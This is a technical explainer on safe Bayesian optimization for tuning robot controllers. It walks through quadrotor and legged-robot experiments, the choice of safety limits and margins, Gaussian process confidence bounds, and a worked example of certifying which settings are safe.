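# Safe exploration in robotics: learning controller settings when performance and safety limits are unknown

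## Why a robot cannot test every controller setting

Safe exploration in robotics is learning by trial in which every trial, not just the final result, must respect stated safety limits. The field lies between control engineering and machine learning. Much of its work starts with a robot whose controller works, but not well. A few adjustable numbers determine how the controller behaves, and better values probably exist. Someone has to run the robot with a new value to find out how good it is, and some values will break the robot.

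A controller turns measurements into commands. A feedback controller repeatedly measures the robot's state, compares it with the desired state, and issues a command that should reduce the difference, called the error. The controller parameters are its adjustable numbers, typically speed limits and gains. A gain sets how strongly a command responds to the error. A setting, θ, is a full set of parameter values.

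### Two gains on a small drone

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuned a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small aircraft with four rotors. Such a drone moves sideways by tilting, and their controller computed the desired tilt u at each time step t from two measurements:

u_t = k₁(x_t − r_t) + k₂v_t

Here x is the drone's position, r the position it should reach, and v its velocity. The gain k₁ sets how strongly the drone reacts to being away from r, and k₂ damps the motion. The setting is the pair θ = (k₁, k₂). In each test, the drone had five seconds to move one metre sideways, and the score combined position error, speed, tilt, rotation and control effort over 350 samples.

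An engineer could calculate the best pair of gains from an accurate model of the drone, but nobody outside the manufacturer had one. The tilt command goes to a second, proprietary controller on board and is subject to time delays, and Berkenkamp and colleagues knew the details of neither. The drone's motion is also nonlinear, so doubling a command does not double the response. A simulator would be inaccurate for the same reasons. Models are still useful for producing a first controller that flies, but the final tuning happens on the real machine.

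Testing every combination of controller settings on a drone is impractical even with two parameters. Berkenkamp and colleagues divided the range from −0.6 to 0.1 for each gain into 100 values, giving 10,000 combinations. At five seconds each, testing them all would take almost 14 hours of flight, not counting battery changes or repeated runs. Six parameters at the same resolution would give a trillion combinations. Many of the runs would also never finish, because positive gains certainly lead to crashes and gains somewhat below −0.4 make the drone unstable.

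Bayesian optimization reduces the number of tests needed. The engineer first tests a few settings on the robot. A computer then fits a probabilistic model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results and uses it to predict a score, with an uncertainty, for every untested setting. A formula called the acquisition function ranks the untested settings by how useful it would be to test them. One simple version adds the predicted score to a multiple of the uncertainty, so a setting can rank high because its predicted score is high or because that prediction is very uncertain. The robot tests the top-ranked setting, the computer updates the model with the result, and the cycle repeats until the robot reaches the maximum number of tests. A few dozen tests can be enough when the controller has few parameters.

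The ordinary method does not account for safety, though. It also tends to pick uncertain settings, which adds to the risk because the most uncertain ones are usually far from any already flown. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that, on the drone, it would have first tried gains of (0.1, 0.1), an unstable setting in the corner of the range farthest from their starting controller.

### How a good score hides a dangerous setting

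Forbidding any setting with a poor predicted score is a reasonable safeguard when bad flying and dangerous flying coincide. They roughly did for the score above, which penalised rotation and effort along with position error, but they do not always.

A follow-up by the same three researchers shows how. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, gave the drone a different controller, which computes a desired sideways acceleration:

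a = (1/τ²)(x_des − x) + (2ζ/τ)(v_des − v)

The time constant τ sets how quickly the drone should respond, and the damping ratio ζ sets how strongly it should resist oscillating. Because τ is in the denominator of the gains, a small τ means high gains. The score was now the root-mean-square tracking error alone, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the target over all samples.

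This score can favour settings that demand too much acceleration or make the drone overshoot. If the drone followed the equation perfectly with ζ = 0.8, cutting τ from 0.9 to 0.3 seconds would lower the tracking error over the five seconds from about 0.45 to 0.26 metres. But the acceleration commanded when the target jumps by one metre would rise from 1.2 to 11 metres per second squared, which is more than gravity. To follow that command without losing height, the drone would have to tilt by almost 49 degrees instead of 7. If the motors or the on-board controller cannot deliver this, the command hits its limit and the drone no longer moves as the equation predicts. In the ideal equation, the squared error is lowest at a damping ratio of 0.5, where the drone overshoots its target by 16 percent of the step. That is 16 centimetres for a one-metre step, which matters more than the average error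 when the drone is next to a wall.

Noise caused the real drone to crash. The change in τ multiplies the drone's response to errors in measured position by nine and to errors in measured velocity by three. When the researchers judged safety by tracking error alone, their algorithm classified time constants as low as 0.3 as safe, and the experiment ended in what they call a "serious crash". They then added a second requirement, that the drone's rotation rate never exceed 0.5 radians per second, because fast rotation is a sign that a drone is oscillating around its target. With that limit in place, the search raised the damping and stopped before reaching the dangerous gains.

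The crash also led the researchers to stop the experiment with only part of the range explored. Runs are often lost even when the hardware survives. In *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020) taught a four-legged robot to jump. They got height and electric-current readings from successful jumps, but from a failed jump they learned only that it had failed. In medical work, a bad setting also acts on a person's body. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, reviewed 110 studies that tuned controllers on real hardware and classified 17 as medical, including studies on exoskeletons, knee and ankle prostheses, and robots that feed patients.

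### The formal problem

Two unknown functions describe the situation. The performance f(θ) says how well the robot does its task with setting θ. The danger g(θ) measures something that must stay low, such as the peak rotation rate, and h is its limit. The task is to

maximise f(θ) subject to g(θ) ≤ h,

with the further condition that g(θₙ) ≤ h holds for every setting θₙ that the robot tries, n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. With several dangers there are several such constraints, and a tested setting has to satisfy all of them. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021), in *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, the journal version of the 2016 work, give essentially this statement. If f and g were known, the problem would be ordinary constrained optimization: strike out the unsafe settings, then search the rest. Since neither is known, the robot has to learn both from runs, and each run returns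 only f(θₙ) and g(θₙ) plus noise. With noise and finite data, certainty is out of reach, so the usual demand is that all the tests together stay safe with a high stated probability, say 1 − δ for some small δ.

Berkenkamp and colleagues apply the safety limit h to the underlying value g(θ), with the noise removed, while Stenger and colleagues formulate the safe problem with the limit on the noisy value from each run. Limiting the underlying value is right when the noise is only sensor error. But when the noise reflects real variation, such as a gust or an imperfect starting position, a setting whose underlying value is just below h can exceed h in nearly half of its runs and still count as safe under the first definition. An engineer who uses that definition therefore needs to set h some way below the level at which harm begins.

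A robot has no evidence about which settings are safe until it tries some, and the runs that would locate the safety limit most precisely are close enough to risk crossing it. The robot can rarely avoid this risk by staying far from the limit, because good settings are often near it too. The drone, for example, could hardly make its one-metre step with a peak rotation below 0.4 radians per second, about 0.1 under the limit of 0.5.

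The robot can make progress if two assumptions hold. The first is a safe seed, a setting known to be safe before learning starts. The second is regularity, which means that neighbouring settings behave alike, so a safe result at one setting is evidence about those close by. The robot can then move outwards from the seed in small steps. The seed must perform better than the safety threshold by some margin. Berkenkamp and colleagues could not set the threshold exactly at the performance of their initial controller, because no neighbouring setting would then have qualified as safe. If dangerous settings separate the seed from the best setting, a robot that tests only what it has reason to believe safe will never reach the best one. The realistic target is therefore the best setting that the robot can reach from the seed in safe steps.

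### Four demands that often get confused

Engineers use the word "constraint" for several different requirements, and an algorithm built for one can be quite wrong for another.

The mildest safety requirement is that only the final setting must be safe, so violations during the search are allowed. Researchers call this constrained Bayesian optimization. A common method multiplies the improvement it expects from a setting by the probability that the setting meets the constraint. This steers the search away from bad regions, but a large enough expected improvement can still outweigh a real chance of violation. The requirement suits simulators and sturdy test benches, where a violation makes a setting useless but does no harm. One example, from Stenger and colleagues, is a controller tuned for low energy use. Unless something limits its tracking error, the best solution is to set all gains to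 zero, which is harmless to test.

Sometimes the engineer can tolerate a few failures. The algorithm then works with a failure budget, a maximum number of violations over the whole search. This makes sense when each failure does limited and roughly predictable damage, such as breaking a leg when there are four spares, but not when a single failure could end the search.

In the jumping experiment, the difficulty was missing data, because a fall left the algorithm without the number it needed from each run. The usual fix is to enter a made-up penalty, but choosing a sensible one takes expert knowledge, and an abrupt one spoils the smoothness on which the model relies. Marco and colleagues instead entered each failure as a label, meaning only that the constraint value there was above the limit. They also estimated the limit from the data, since nobody knew it beforehand. The robot learned to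 jump significantly higher than it had with hand tuning. Their algorithm picks its first setting at random, and they expect some failures, which they describe as "undesired but not catastrophic". Missing data can occur together with any of the other three demands, because it concerns what a run measures rather than how many failures are acceptable.

The last and strictest requirement is that every test be safe, which is what safe exploration means. This requirement is appropriate when a single violation could injure someone, destroy the robot or end the project. However, it requires at least one starting setting known to be safe and assumptions about how quickly danger can change from one setting to the next. It also rules out any setting that the robot cannot reach through a series of safe tests. If a fall would only scuff the robot's shell and delay work by a minute, requiring every test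 to be safe is probably a mistake.

### From robot gaits to safe tuning

Stenger and colleagues trace Bayesian optimization to work by Kushner in 1964 and date its first hardware use in robotics and control to 2007. That year, in *Automatic Gait Optimization with Gaussian Process Regression*, Lizotte, Wang and colleagues tuned the walk of a four-legged robot, once for speed and once for smoothness. The local search methods then in use could get stuck on a mediocre gait, discarded old measurements after each step and did not model noise. By modelling all the results together, Lizotte and colleagues needed far fewer gait trials than the best local gradient methods. Other groups later applied the approach to humanoid, snake-like and two-legged robots. This early work did not explicitly address safety.

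In 2015, Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause published SafeOpt, an algorithm that tests only settings it predicts will, with high probability, perform above a threshold. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a modified version on the drone the same year and presented the work at a robotics conference in 2016. They describe it as the first use of safe Bayesian optimization on a real robot. Their 2016 follow-up separated the safety limits from the performance score, as in the problem described above.

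Only a minority of hardware studies use safe methods. Of the 110 that Stenger and colleagues reviewed, 57 used plain Bayesian optimization, 16 used safe exploration, 10 handled unknown constraints and 5 handled crashes, with some studies counted more than once. The 57 were not necessarily reckless, since many robots can fail a test without harm. The expense of testing also limits safe methods, because cautious steps use up runs. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (Wang, 2024), which tuned several coupled control loops of an electric motor, reports that hardware tests are too expensive to allow hundreds or thousands of exploratory trials.

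## Choosing what to measure and finding a first safe setting

Because hardware runs are expensive, the engineer has to decide what to measure before the first run. The learning algorithm receives only the few numbers that a formula extracts from each run's recording, so it cannot avoid a hazard that the formula leaves out. The engineer also has to give the algorithm one safe setting to start from.

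### Turning a run into scores

During a run, a computer records a trajectory, which consists of the sensor readings and commands at every time step. Stenger and colleagues show how to turn a trajectory into a performance score, with the example of a cart that balances a pole. They first choose a test that resembles the task the finished controller will face, in this case a 30-second run in which the cart's target position jumps three times. Their formula then averages the errors and the control effort over the run, with a weight for each. The formula requires no equations of motion or knowledge of the controller's inner workings, so the same method suits a drone with a proprietary on-board controller.

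Averages suit performance because a brief error matters little if the rest of the run goes well. A single bad moment can break a robot, though, so a danger score usually takes the worst moment of the run:

g(θ) = max over t of d(x_t)

Here x_t is the robot's state at time t, and d measures the danger at that instant, for example the tilt angle, the torque in a joint or how far the robot has overshot its target. For an obstacle, the danger is greatest when the robot is closest to it. Since g must rise with danger, g(θ) is minus the smallest distance to the obstacle, and a rule to stay at least 0.3 metres away becomes g(θ) ≤ −0.3.

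An average can hide a brief violation. In one experiment in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, the drone followed a circle with a radius of one metre, and one of the safety limits was a root-mean-square tracking error of 0.2 metres. A drone that strayed half a metre for a tenth of the run and otherwise followed the circle perfectly would have an error of only 0.16 metres, so it would meet the limit even if it had hit a wall 40 centimetres from the circle. A second limit, on the peak rotation rate, might or might not rule out such a deviation.

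*Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Widmer, Kang and colleagues, 2023) uses tracking error to measure both performance and danger on the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The performance measure sums the error over the run, and the danger measure takes its largest single value. The safety guarantee also has to cover the time between measurements, so the paper assumes a known bound on how far the robot's state can move from one measurement to the next. Legged robots typically measure their state 500 to 1,000 times a second, which keeps this distance small. The drone's 350 samples in five seconds are 14 milliseconds apart, and at 100 degrees per second its tilt would change by 1.4 degrees in that time, so the recorded peak can be slightly lower than the real one.

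Each hazard needs its own score and limit. If the engineer combined tilt and torque into one score, a low torque could offset a tilt large enough to tip the robot over.

A graded danger score can also warn of a crash in advance, which a yes/no crash signal cannot do. If an engineer raises a gain in equal steps and records peak tilts of 12, 18 and 24 degrees, the next step will probably reach 30. A crash detector would report "no crash" for all three runs, and its output would change only when the robot crashed. Algorithms can learn from yes/no labels, as the jumping robot's did, but they need some crashes to do so, which rules out this approach when every test must be safe.

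### Setting the limit

To set h, the engineer starts from the level at which harm begins, such as a motor's torque rating or the tilt at which a robot tips over. Some scores, such as the one used to limit the drone's rotation rate, are only warning signs and have no such level.

The limit also has to allow for variation between runs. Suppose that a robot tips over at 30 degrees, and that its peak tilt varies with a standard deviation of 2 degrees when the engineer repeats the same setting. Subtracting a margin of two standard deviations gives

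h = 30 − 2 × 2 = 26 degrees.

The algorithm then has to keep g(θ), the underlying peak tilt around which the individual runs vary, at or below 26 degrees.

With this margin, an algorithm that limits only the underlying value can also keep most single runs below 30 degrees. Stenger and colleagues also give a version that requires the result to respect the limit with probability α. If the variation follows a normal distribution, each choice of α corresponds to a margin. The table gives the risk in the worst case, when every tested setting lies exactly at h.

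| Margin in standard deviations | h | Chance that one run exceeds 30° | Chance that at least one of 50 runs does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28° | 16% | over 99% |
| 2 | 26° | 2.3% | 68% |
| 3 | 24° | 0.13% | 6.5% |
| 4 | 22° | 0.003% | 0.2% |

A margin of two standard deviations is therefore fairly weak for a long search near the limit, although most searches also include many tests well below that limit.

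These percentages hold only if the variation is normally distributed. If the engineer knows only the standard deviation, the chance of exceeding a two-standard-deviation margin can be as high as 20 percent. The standard deviation is also an estimate. When ten runs give a value of 2 degrees, the true value could plausibly be as high as 3.3 degrees. Some of the measured variation may be sensor error rather than actual tilt, which would make the margin larger than necessary. But a sensor that always reads 4 degrees too low uses up the entire margin without changing the standard deviation.

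Variation can also differ between settings. High gains amplify sensor noise, so an aggressive setting may vary more than the calm one that the engineer repeated. If its standard deviation is 4 degrees, a limit of 26 is only one standard deviation below 30, and a setting at that limit exceeds 30 degrees in 16 percent of runs. Some models let the noise vary with the setting, but Stenger and colleagues note that they tend to need more data. The margin also does not cover the algorithm's uncertainty about untested settings. The algorithm has to allow for that separately by requiring a cautious estimate of g(θ), not just the best guess, to stay below 26.

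A larger margin is not always possible. Berkenkamp and colleagues modelled the noise in the drone's peak rotation rate with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians per second. Subtracting two standard deviations from their limit of 0.5 would leave 0.3, which would rule out almost every useful setting because the one-metre step itself needs about 0.4. An engineer could make the runs more repeatable, for example by placing the drone more precisely at the start. Otherwise, the engineer would have to choose an easier manoeuvre or accept a higher risk per run.

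For the electric motor, Wang reports separately on a high-probability safety criterion and a hard limit on the signal. The search maintained the criterion, and the hardware runs did not violate the limit. Both results are useful because a search can satisfy a probabilistic criterion and still include a harmful run.

### Where the first safe setting comes from

Safe exploration algorithms generally take the safe seed on trust. In the practical version that Berkenkamp and colleagues used on the drone, the safe set after n tests is

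Sₙ = S₀ ∪ {θ : uₙ(θ) ≤ h}

where S₀ is the seed and uₙ(θ) is the model's upper estimate of the danger. With several hazards, a setting outside the seed has to pass this test for each of them. The seed stays in the set whatever the tests show, so the safety guarantee fails if the seed is unsafe.

It is sensible to run the seed several times before the search starts, both to check that it is safe and to estimate the noise. If ten runs have an average peak tilt of 18 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, the average is uncertain by about 0.6 degrees and is comfortably below 26 degrees. The engineer still needs some reason to believe the first run will be safe.

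The easiest place to get a first safe setting is a hand-tuned controller that already runs on the robot. Its record is good evidence of safety, but only for the conditions in which it has run. When the drone flew in a circle at 1 metre per second, aggressive gains performed best. At 1.8 metres per second such gains were unsafe, because the drone reached the limits of its motors and lagged behind its target. A working controller's settings can also be close to unstable ones, as were the gains of −0.4 and −0.4 that the first drone experiment started from. The controller's record doesn't show how close they are, which is a good reason to make the first few tests very near the starting setting.

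An engineer without a working controller can design one from a model. Robust design specifies a range of possible models and looks for a controller that remains stable for all of them. It can mislead when the real robot lies outside that range. Widmer and colleagues started from a conservative, stable feedback controller, a choice that they say prior knowledge of a robot's dynamics usually allows. They had a good model of the Go1's body, but it left out friction in the joints and the behaviour of the motors. The torques that they calculated from the model did not produce the intended motion on the real robot. They therefore added a feedback correction:

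commanded torque = calculated torque + k_p(x* − x) + k_d(v* − v)

Here x* and v* are the desired joint positions and velocities, x and v are the measured ones, and k_p and k_d are the gains to tune.

Simulation lets the engineer test thousands of settings without risk, but a setting can look safe only because the simulator is wrong. For example, a simulator that omits a delay in the motors will usually make high gains look more stable than they are. Optimization makes this worse because it tends to select settings that benefit from the simulator's errors. Stenger and colleagues warn against this overfitting. Their simplest remedy is to optimize over several random variations of the simulation, and a more demanding one is to search for the mismatch between simulator and robot that does the most harm. Widmer and colleagues added disturbances at each joint of their simulated robot to imitate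 the gap between simulation and reality. The disturbances could destabilise the robot, so even in simulation the team started from a controller that was safe but not very good.

*SafeAPT* (2022) describes a method that takes many candidates from simulation instead of one. The robot first learns a collection of different policies in simulation, and a probabilistic model then predicts the performance and safety of each on the real robot. With safety converted to danger, the score that decides which policy to try next is

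expected improvement × 1 if μ(x) + κσ(x) ≤ h, and × 0 otherwise.

Here x is the simulated outcome of a policy, μ(x) is its predicted danger, σ(x) is the uncertainty of that prediction, and κ sets the degree of caution. A policy that fails the safety test scores zero, however promising it looks. Each hardware run updates the model, but the first trial happens before any of these updates, so its safety depends on the accuracy of the initial predictions. A cautious engineer would consider the simulator's likely error when choosing κ.

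The remaining source of a first safe setting is a deliberately slow one. The second drone controller started with a time constant of 0.9 seconds, which makes the drone respond gently. On the circle, the initial time constant was so large that the drone lagged behind its moving target and flew a smaller circle. This is harmless in an empty room, but the drone could hit a pillar just inside the path. Weak gains can also be dangerous on a robot that has to hold itself up. With all its feedback gains set to zero, the Go1 would have only the calculated torques, which had already failed to produce the intended motion. Whether a slower setting is safer therefore needs checking for each robot. The choice of seed also affects which settings the search can reach later.

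### Choosing ranges and scales

The engineer also has to choose the range of settings the algorithm can try. A wide range takes more tests to search, and a narrow one may leave out the best setting. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that in practice one would exclude settings already known to be unsafe, such as the drone's positive gains. A stability calculation can also rule out part of the range without a run, if the engineer trusts the model behind it.

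Fewer parameters make the search easier. The Go1 has twelve motors, and separate position and velocity gains for each would give 24 parameters. Widmer and colleagues gave corresponding motors on each leg the same gains, which reduced the number to six. This assumes the legs are similar enough to share gains.

The form of a parameter also matters. The drone's position gain is 1/τ², so reducing τ from 0.9 to 0.8 seconds raises the gain by 27 percent, while reducing τ from 0.4 to 0.3 seconds raises the gain by 78 percent. The same step in τ therefore raises the gain by a much larger percentage at the aggressive end of the range, where τ is small. Using the logarithm of τ would make equal steps change the gain by equal percentages.

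Stenger and colleagues recommend rescaling each parameter to run from 0 to 1. This also rescales the length scale, which is the distance over which the model expects two settings to have related results. For the drone's first controller, each gain had a range of 0.7 and a length scale of 0.05, or about 0.07 after rescaling. If an engineer doubled the range but kept the rescaled value of 0.07, the length scale would become 0.1 in the original units. The model would then treat a safe result as evidence about settings twice as far away, even though the drone had not changed.

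Scores also need common scales. The drone's algorithm tests the candidate setting with the largest uncertainty in any score, and an uncertainty of 2 degrees is a much larger number than the same uncertainty written as 0.035 radians. For ordinary Bayesian optimization, Stenger and colleagues recommend shifting and scaling the results to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, but this can be dangerous for a safety score. Suppose the first few runs have an average peak tilt of 18 degrees and a standard deviation of 4, so the limit of 26 becomes 2 on the new scale. A typical model starts by predicting 0 for every untested setting, with a standard deviation of 1. If the algorithm accepts any setting whose prediction plus two standard deviations is at most 2, it will accept settings far from every test, with no evidence that they are safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues avoided this by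 measuring danger relative to the limit. Their model starts by predicting zero, which is exactly the limit, for every untested setting, and the added uncertainty rules each one out until nearby tests show that it is safe.

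## Predicting whether an untested setting is safe

To decide which settings a robot may try next, the algorithm needs a cautious estimate of how dangerous each untested setting is. Gaussian process regression provides this estimate, and the same formulas apply to the performance score.

### What the model assumes before any test

A Gaussian process treats the unknown danger at each setting as a random quantity, and it assumes that the dangers at any group of settings jointly follow a normal distribution. The version of this distribution that holds before the first test is called the prior. It has a mean, which engineers usually set to zero, and a kernel k(θ, θ′), which gives the covariance between the dangers at two settings θ and θ′. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

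k(θ, θ′) = κ² exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

Here d is the distance between the two settings, κ² is the prior variance and ℓ is the length scale. Under the prior, a danger score has a 68 percent probability of lying within one standard deviation of zero, between −κ and κ. The correlation between the scores of two settings is 0.88 when they are half a length scale apart, 0.61 at one length scale and 0.14 at two.

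When there are several parameters, Stenger and colleagues recommend giving each its own length scale. The model then divides the difference in each parameter by its length scale before combining the results into a distance.

The squared-exponential kernel assumes that danger changes very smoothly as the controller settings change. Matérn kernels allow rougher functions. The drone experiments in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* used a Matérn kernel whose predictions have a slope everywhere, but the slope can change abruptly.

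The model also assumes that the noise in each measured danger has a variance of λ.

### From test results to a safety rule

After n tests, the model combines the prior with the results. The updated distribution, called the posterior, has this mean and variance at any setting θ:

μₙ(θ) = kₙ(θ)ᵀ (Kₙ + λI)⁻¹ yₙ

σₙ²(θ) = k(θ, θ) − kₙ(θ)ᵀ (Kₙ + λI)⁻¹ kₙ(θ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- yₙ is the column of n measured dangers.
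- kₙ(θ) is the column of covariances between θ and each tested setting. The ᵀ turns it into a row.
- Kₙ is the n-by-n table of covariances among the tested settings.
- I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so λI adds the noise variance to each diagonal entry of Kₙ.
- The ⁻¹ denotes the matrix inverse.

The mean is a weighted sum of the measured dangers. Tests near θ usually count most, and the inverse matrix prevents two neighbouring tests from counting as two independent pieces of evidence. The variance starts at its prior value, k(θ, θ), and falls by the amount the tests explain. The measured dangers do not appear in the variance formula, so the uncertainty depends only on where the robot has tested.

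The upper confidence bound adds a safety allowance to the prediction:

u(θ) = μ(θ) + βσ(θ)

The factor β sets the degree of caution. The algorithm certifies a setting as safe when u(θ) ≤ h.

This rule is about the underlying danger. To predict the next run's noisy result instead, the engineer would replace σ² with σ² + λ.

### A worked example

This example has a single parameter θ, measured in units of the length scale so that ℓ = 1. The prior has mean 0, variance 1 and a squared-exponential kernel, and the noise variance is 0.01. The limit h is 1 and β is 2.

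Before any test, every setting has a predicted danger of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The upper bound is 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 for every setting, which is above the limit, so the rule certifies no setting as safe. The robot can run only its safe seed, θ = 0.

Suppose that the seed returns a danger of 0. With one test, Kₙ + λI is just the number 1.01, and the formulas become

μ(θ) = exp(−θ²/2) × 0 / 1.01 = 0

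σ²(θ) = 1 − exp(−θ²) / 1.01

The upper bound is now 2σ(θ), which is at most 1 when σ²(θ) is at most 0.25. Therefore

exp(−θ²) ≥ 0.75 × 1.01 = 0.7575

|θ| ≤ √(−ln 0.7575) ≈ 0.53

One safe result is enough to certify every setting within about 0.53 length scales of the seed. The upper bound is 0.96 at θ = 0.5 and 1.11 at θ = 0.6.

Running the seed again would barely move the edge. Ten results averaging 0 would shift it from 0.527 to 0.535, because nearly all the uncertainty there comes from distance from the seed rather than noise. The choice of kernel matters much more, since the drone's type of Matérn kernel with the same length scale would put the edge at 0.36.

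The robot next tests θ = 0.5 and measures a danger of 0.3. Kₙ + λI now has 1.01 in both diagonal positions and 0.882, the covariance between the two tested settings, in the other two. Write k₁ for the covariance between θ and the first test, and k₂ for the covariance between θ and the second. The formulas then give

μ(θ) = 1.256k₂ − 1.097k₁

σ²(θ) = 1 − 4.186(k₁² + k₂²) + 7.315k₁k₂

At θ = 0.8, k₁ is 0.726 and k₂ is 0.956, so the predicted danger is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.21. The upper bound is 0.40 + 2 × 0.21, or about 0.83, down from 1.38 before the second test. This setting, which was previously forbidden, is therefore now certified.

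The prediction of 0.40 is higher than either measurement because the model continues the upward trend between them. The result of the second test therefore affects both ends of the certified region:

| Danger measured at θ = 0.5 | Certified settings |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.73 to 1.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.92 to 0.92 |
| 0.6 | −1.13 to 0.66 |

Measuring a higher danger on the right shrinks the safe region on that side, but it also extends the region on the left, where the robot has tested nothing. This happens because, under the model, a danger that rises to the right probably falls to the left. With a measurement of 0.6, the upper bound at θ = −0.5 is only 0.27. If danger rises equally on both sides of the seed, the true value there is about 0.6 and the bound is wrong. A safety guarantee has to assume that such functions do not occur.

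### Where the guarantee comes from

If the danger function is a random draw from the prior, β = 2 means that the true danger at any one setting has a 2.3 percent chance of exceeding its upper bound. But the algorithm checks thousands of settings after every test, so the chance that at least one bound fails can be much larger.

The robot's danger function is also fixed but unknown, rather than a random draw, and only the measurements vary by chance. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, explain that safety guarantees need bounds that hold for this fixed function. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved the bound used most often in analyses of safe exploration. This bound depends on the following quantities.

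**The norm bound B.** Each kernel has an associated set of functions, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space or RKHS. It contains weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred on different settings,

g(θ) = a₁k(θ, θ₁) + a₂k(θ, θ₂) + …

and the limits of such sums. The RKHS norm ‖g‖ measures how large and how abrupt a function is, relative to the kernel. For a finite sum, its square is the total of aᵢaⱼk(θᵢ, θⱼ) over all pairs i and j. The theorem assumes that the danger function belongs to this set and that its norm is at most a known number B.

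With the example's kernel, a function that rises from 0 to 1 over two length scales has a norm of at least 1.01. The minimum is 2.1 if the rise takes half a length scale, and 10 if it takes a tenth. The troublesome function above, with a danger of 0 at the seed and 0.6 at half a length scale on either side, has a norm of at least 3.8, so assuming B = 2 rules it out. Assuming B = 1 would rule out every danger above 1, so the whole range would be classified as safe before the robot had moved.

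**The noise level R.** The measurement errors must average zero and be R-sub-Gaussian, which means that large errors are no more common than the following condition allows:

E[exp(sε)] ≤ exp(s²R²/2) for every number s

Here ε is the error and E is the expected value given everything that has happened so far. Normally distributed noise with standard deviation R meets the condition, and so does zero-mean noise that always lies between −R and R.

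The maximum information gain γ_t is the largest reduction in uncertainty about g that any t tests could produce. In the worked example, the first test gains 2.31 units of information. A second test would add 0.34 units at the same setting, or 1.59 at a setting half a length scale away. *Efficient kernelized bandit algorithms via exploration distributions* (2025) describes γ_t as the kernel's effective dimension. For the squared-exponential kernel with d parameters, γ_t grows no faster than a multiple of (ln t)^(d+1), so it increases slowly with the number of tests but can increase quickly with the number of parameters.

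The factor for test t is then

β_t = B + R√(2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|g(θ) − μ_{t−1}(θ)| ≤ β_t σ_{t−1}(θ)

for every setting θ and every test number t, all together. If an engineer chose δ = 0.05 and could repeat the entire search many times with fresh noise, at least 95 percent of the searches would have no failed bound at any setting or time.

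If all the bounds hold, every certified setting is safe, so a robot that runs only a safe seed and certified settings never runs an unsafe one. The 5 percent chance that at least one bound fails applies to the whole search and does not grow with each test. The chance of running an unsafe setting may be smaller, because a bound can fail at a setting the robot never runs.

When there are several dangers, the bounds on all of them must hold at the same time. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* achieves this by treating the performance and danger scores as one larger function. Each run then counts as several measurements in the information gain, which raises β.

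The two parts of β_t correspond to two sources of error. Even with perfect measurements, the model would be wrong between the tested settings, and Chowdhury and Gopalan show that this error is at most Bσ. The second source is measurement noise. To bound its effect for all tests at once, they use the noise to construct a quantity, updated after each test, whose expected value never exceeds 1. Such a quantity has at most a δ chance of exceeding 1/δ. They apply this fact at the first test where the bound fails, which covers every test without dividing δ among them.

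### What the guarantee costs

The theorem requires the model to use a noise variance of λ = 1 + 2/T, where T is the planned number of tests, however small the real noise is. If B = 2, R = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and T = 50 in the worked example, the model must assume a noise variance of 1.04 instead of 0.01. After one measurement of 0 at the seed, β is about 2.3 and the standard deviation there is 0.71, so the upper bound is 1.64. The robot would need five measurements of 0 before the bound at the seed itself fell below 1.

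Part of this caution is avoidable. The maximum information gain describes the most informative tests that the robot could have run, and it is often hard to calculate. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe replaced it with a quantity calculated from the tests the robot did run. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a version that also allows a smaller noise variance. For λ up to 1, it is

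βₙ = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + Kₙ/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

where det is the determinant, a single number calculated from the matrix. With the example's original noise variance of 0.01, one test gives β = 2 + √(4.62 + 5.99), or about 5.3. The certified region then reaches 0.16 length scales from the seed. This is better than certifying nothing, but much less than the 0.53 that β = 2 allowed. The second test at θ = 0.5 would have been forbidden.

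Many engineers choose a constant β. The drone experiments used β = 2, which roughly limits the probability of failure in each test rather than over the whole search. *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2022) used 5 or 10 in several of its simulations. A constant chosen this way may work well, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

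The theorem also assumes that the kernel and its length scale are known in advance. Ordinary Bayesian optimization usually estimates them from the results as the search proceeds. The drone researchers fixed them before the experiments, because a model that adjusts its length scale to a few early results can produce bounds that don't contain the true function. If those results vary little, the model could choose a long length scale and classify distant settings as safe too early.

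### Adding a limit on how fast danger can change

The original SafeOpt algorithm used a second piece of knowledge, a Lipschitz constant L. This is a limit on how fast danger can change between any two settings:

|g(θ) − g(θ′)| ≤ L × distance between θ and θ′

If L is 200 degrees of tilt per unit of gain, for example, changing the gain by 0.01 can raise the peak tilt by at most 2 degrees. SafeOpt certifies a new setting θ′ when some setting θ that is already in the safe set satisfies

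u(θ) + L × distance between θ and θ′ ≤ h

In the worked example with β = 2, the first test gives an upper bound of 0.20 at the seed, which is 0.80 below the limit. If danger can rise by at most 1 per length scale, the algorithm can certify settings up to 0.80 length scales away, compared with 0.53 using the confidence bounds alone. If danger can rise by 2 per length scale, the distance is only 0.40. Both methods certify settings to the same distance when the maximum rise per length scale, L, is about 1.5.

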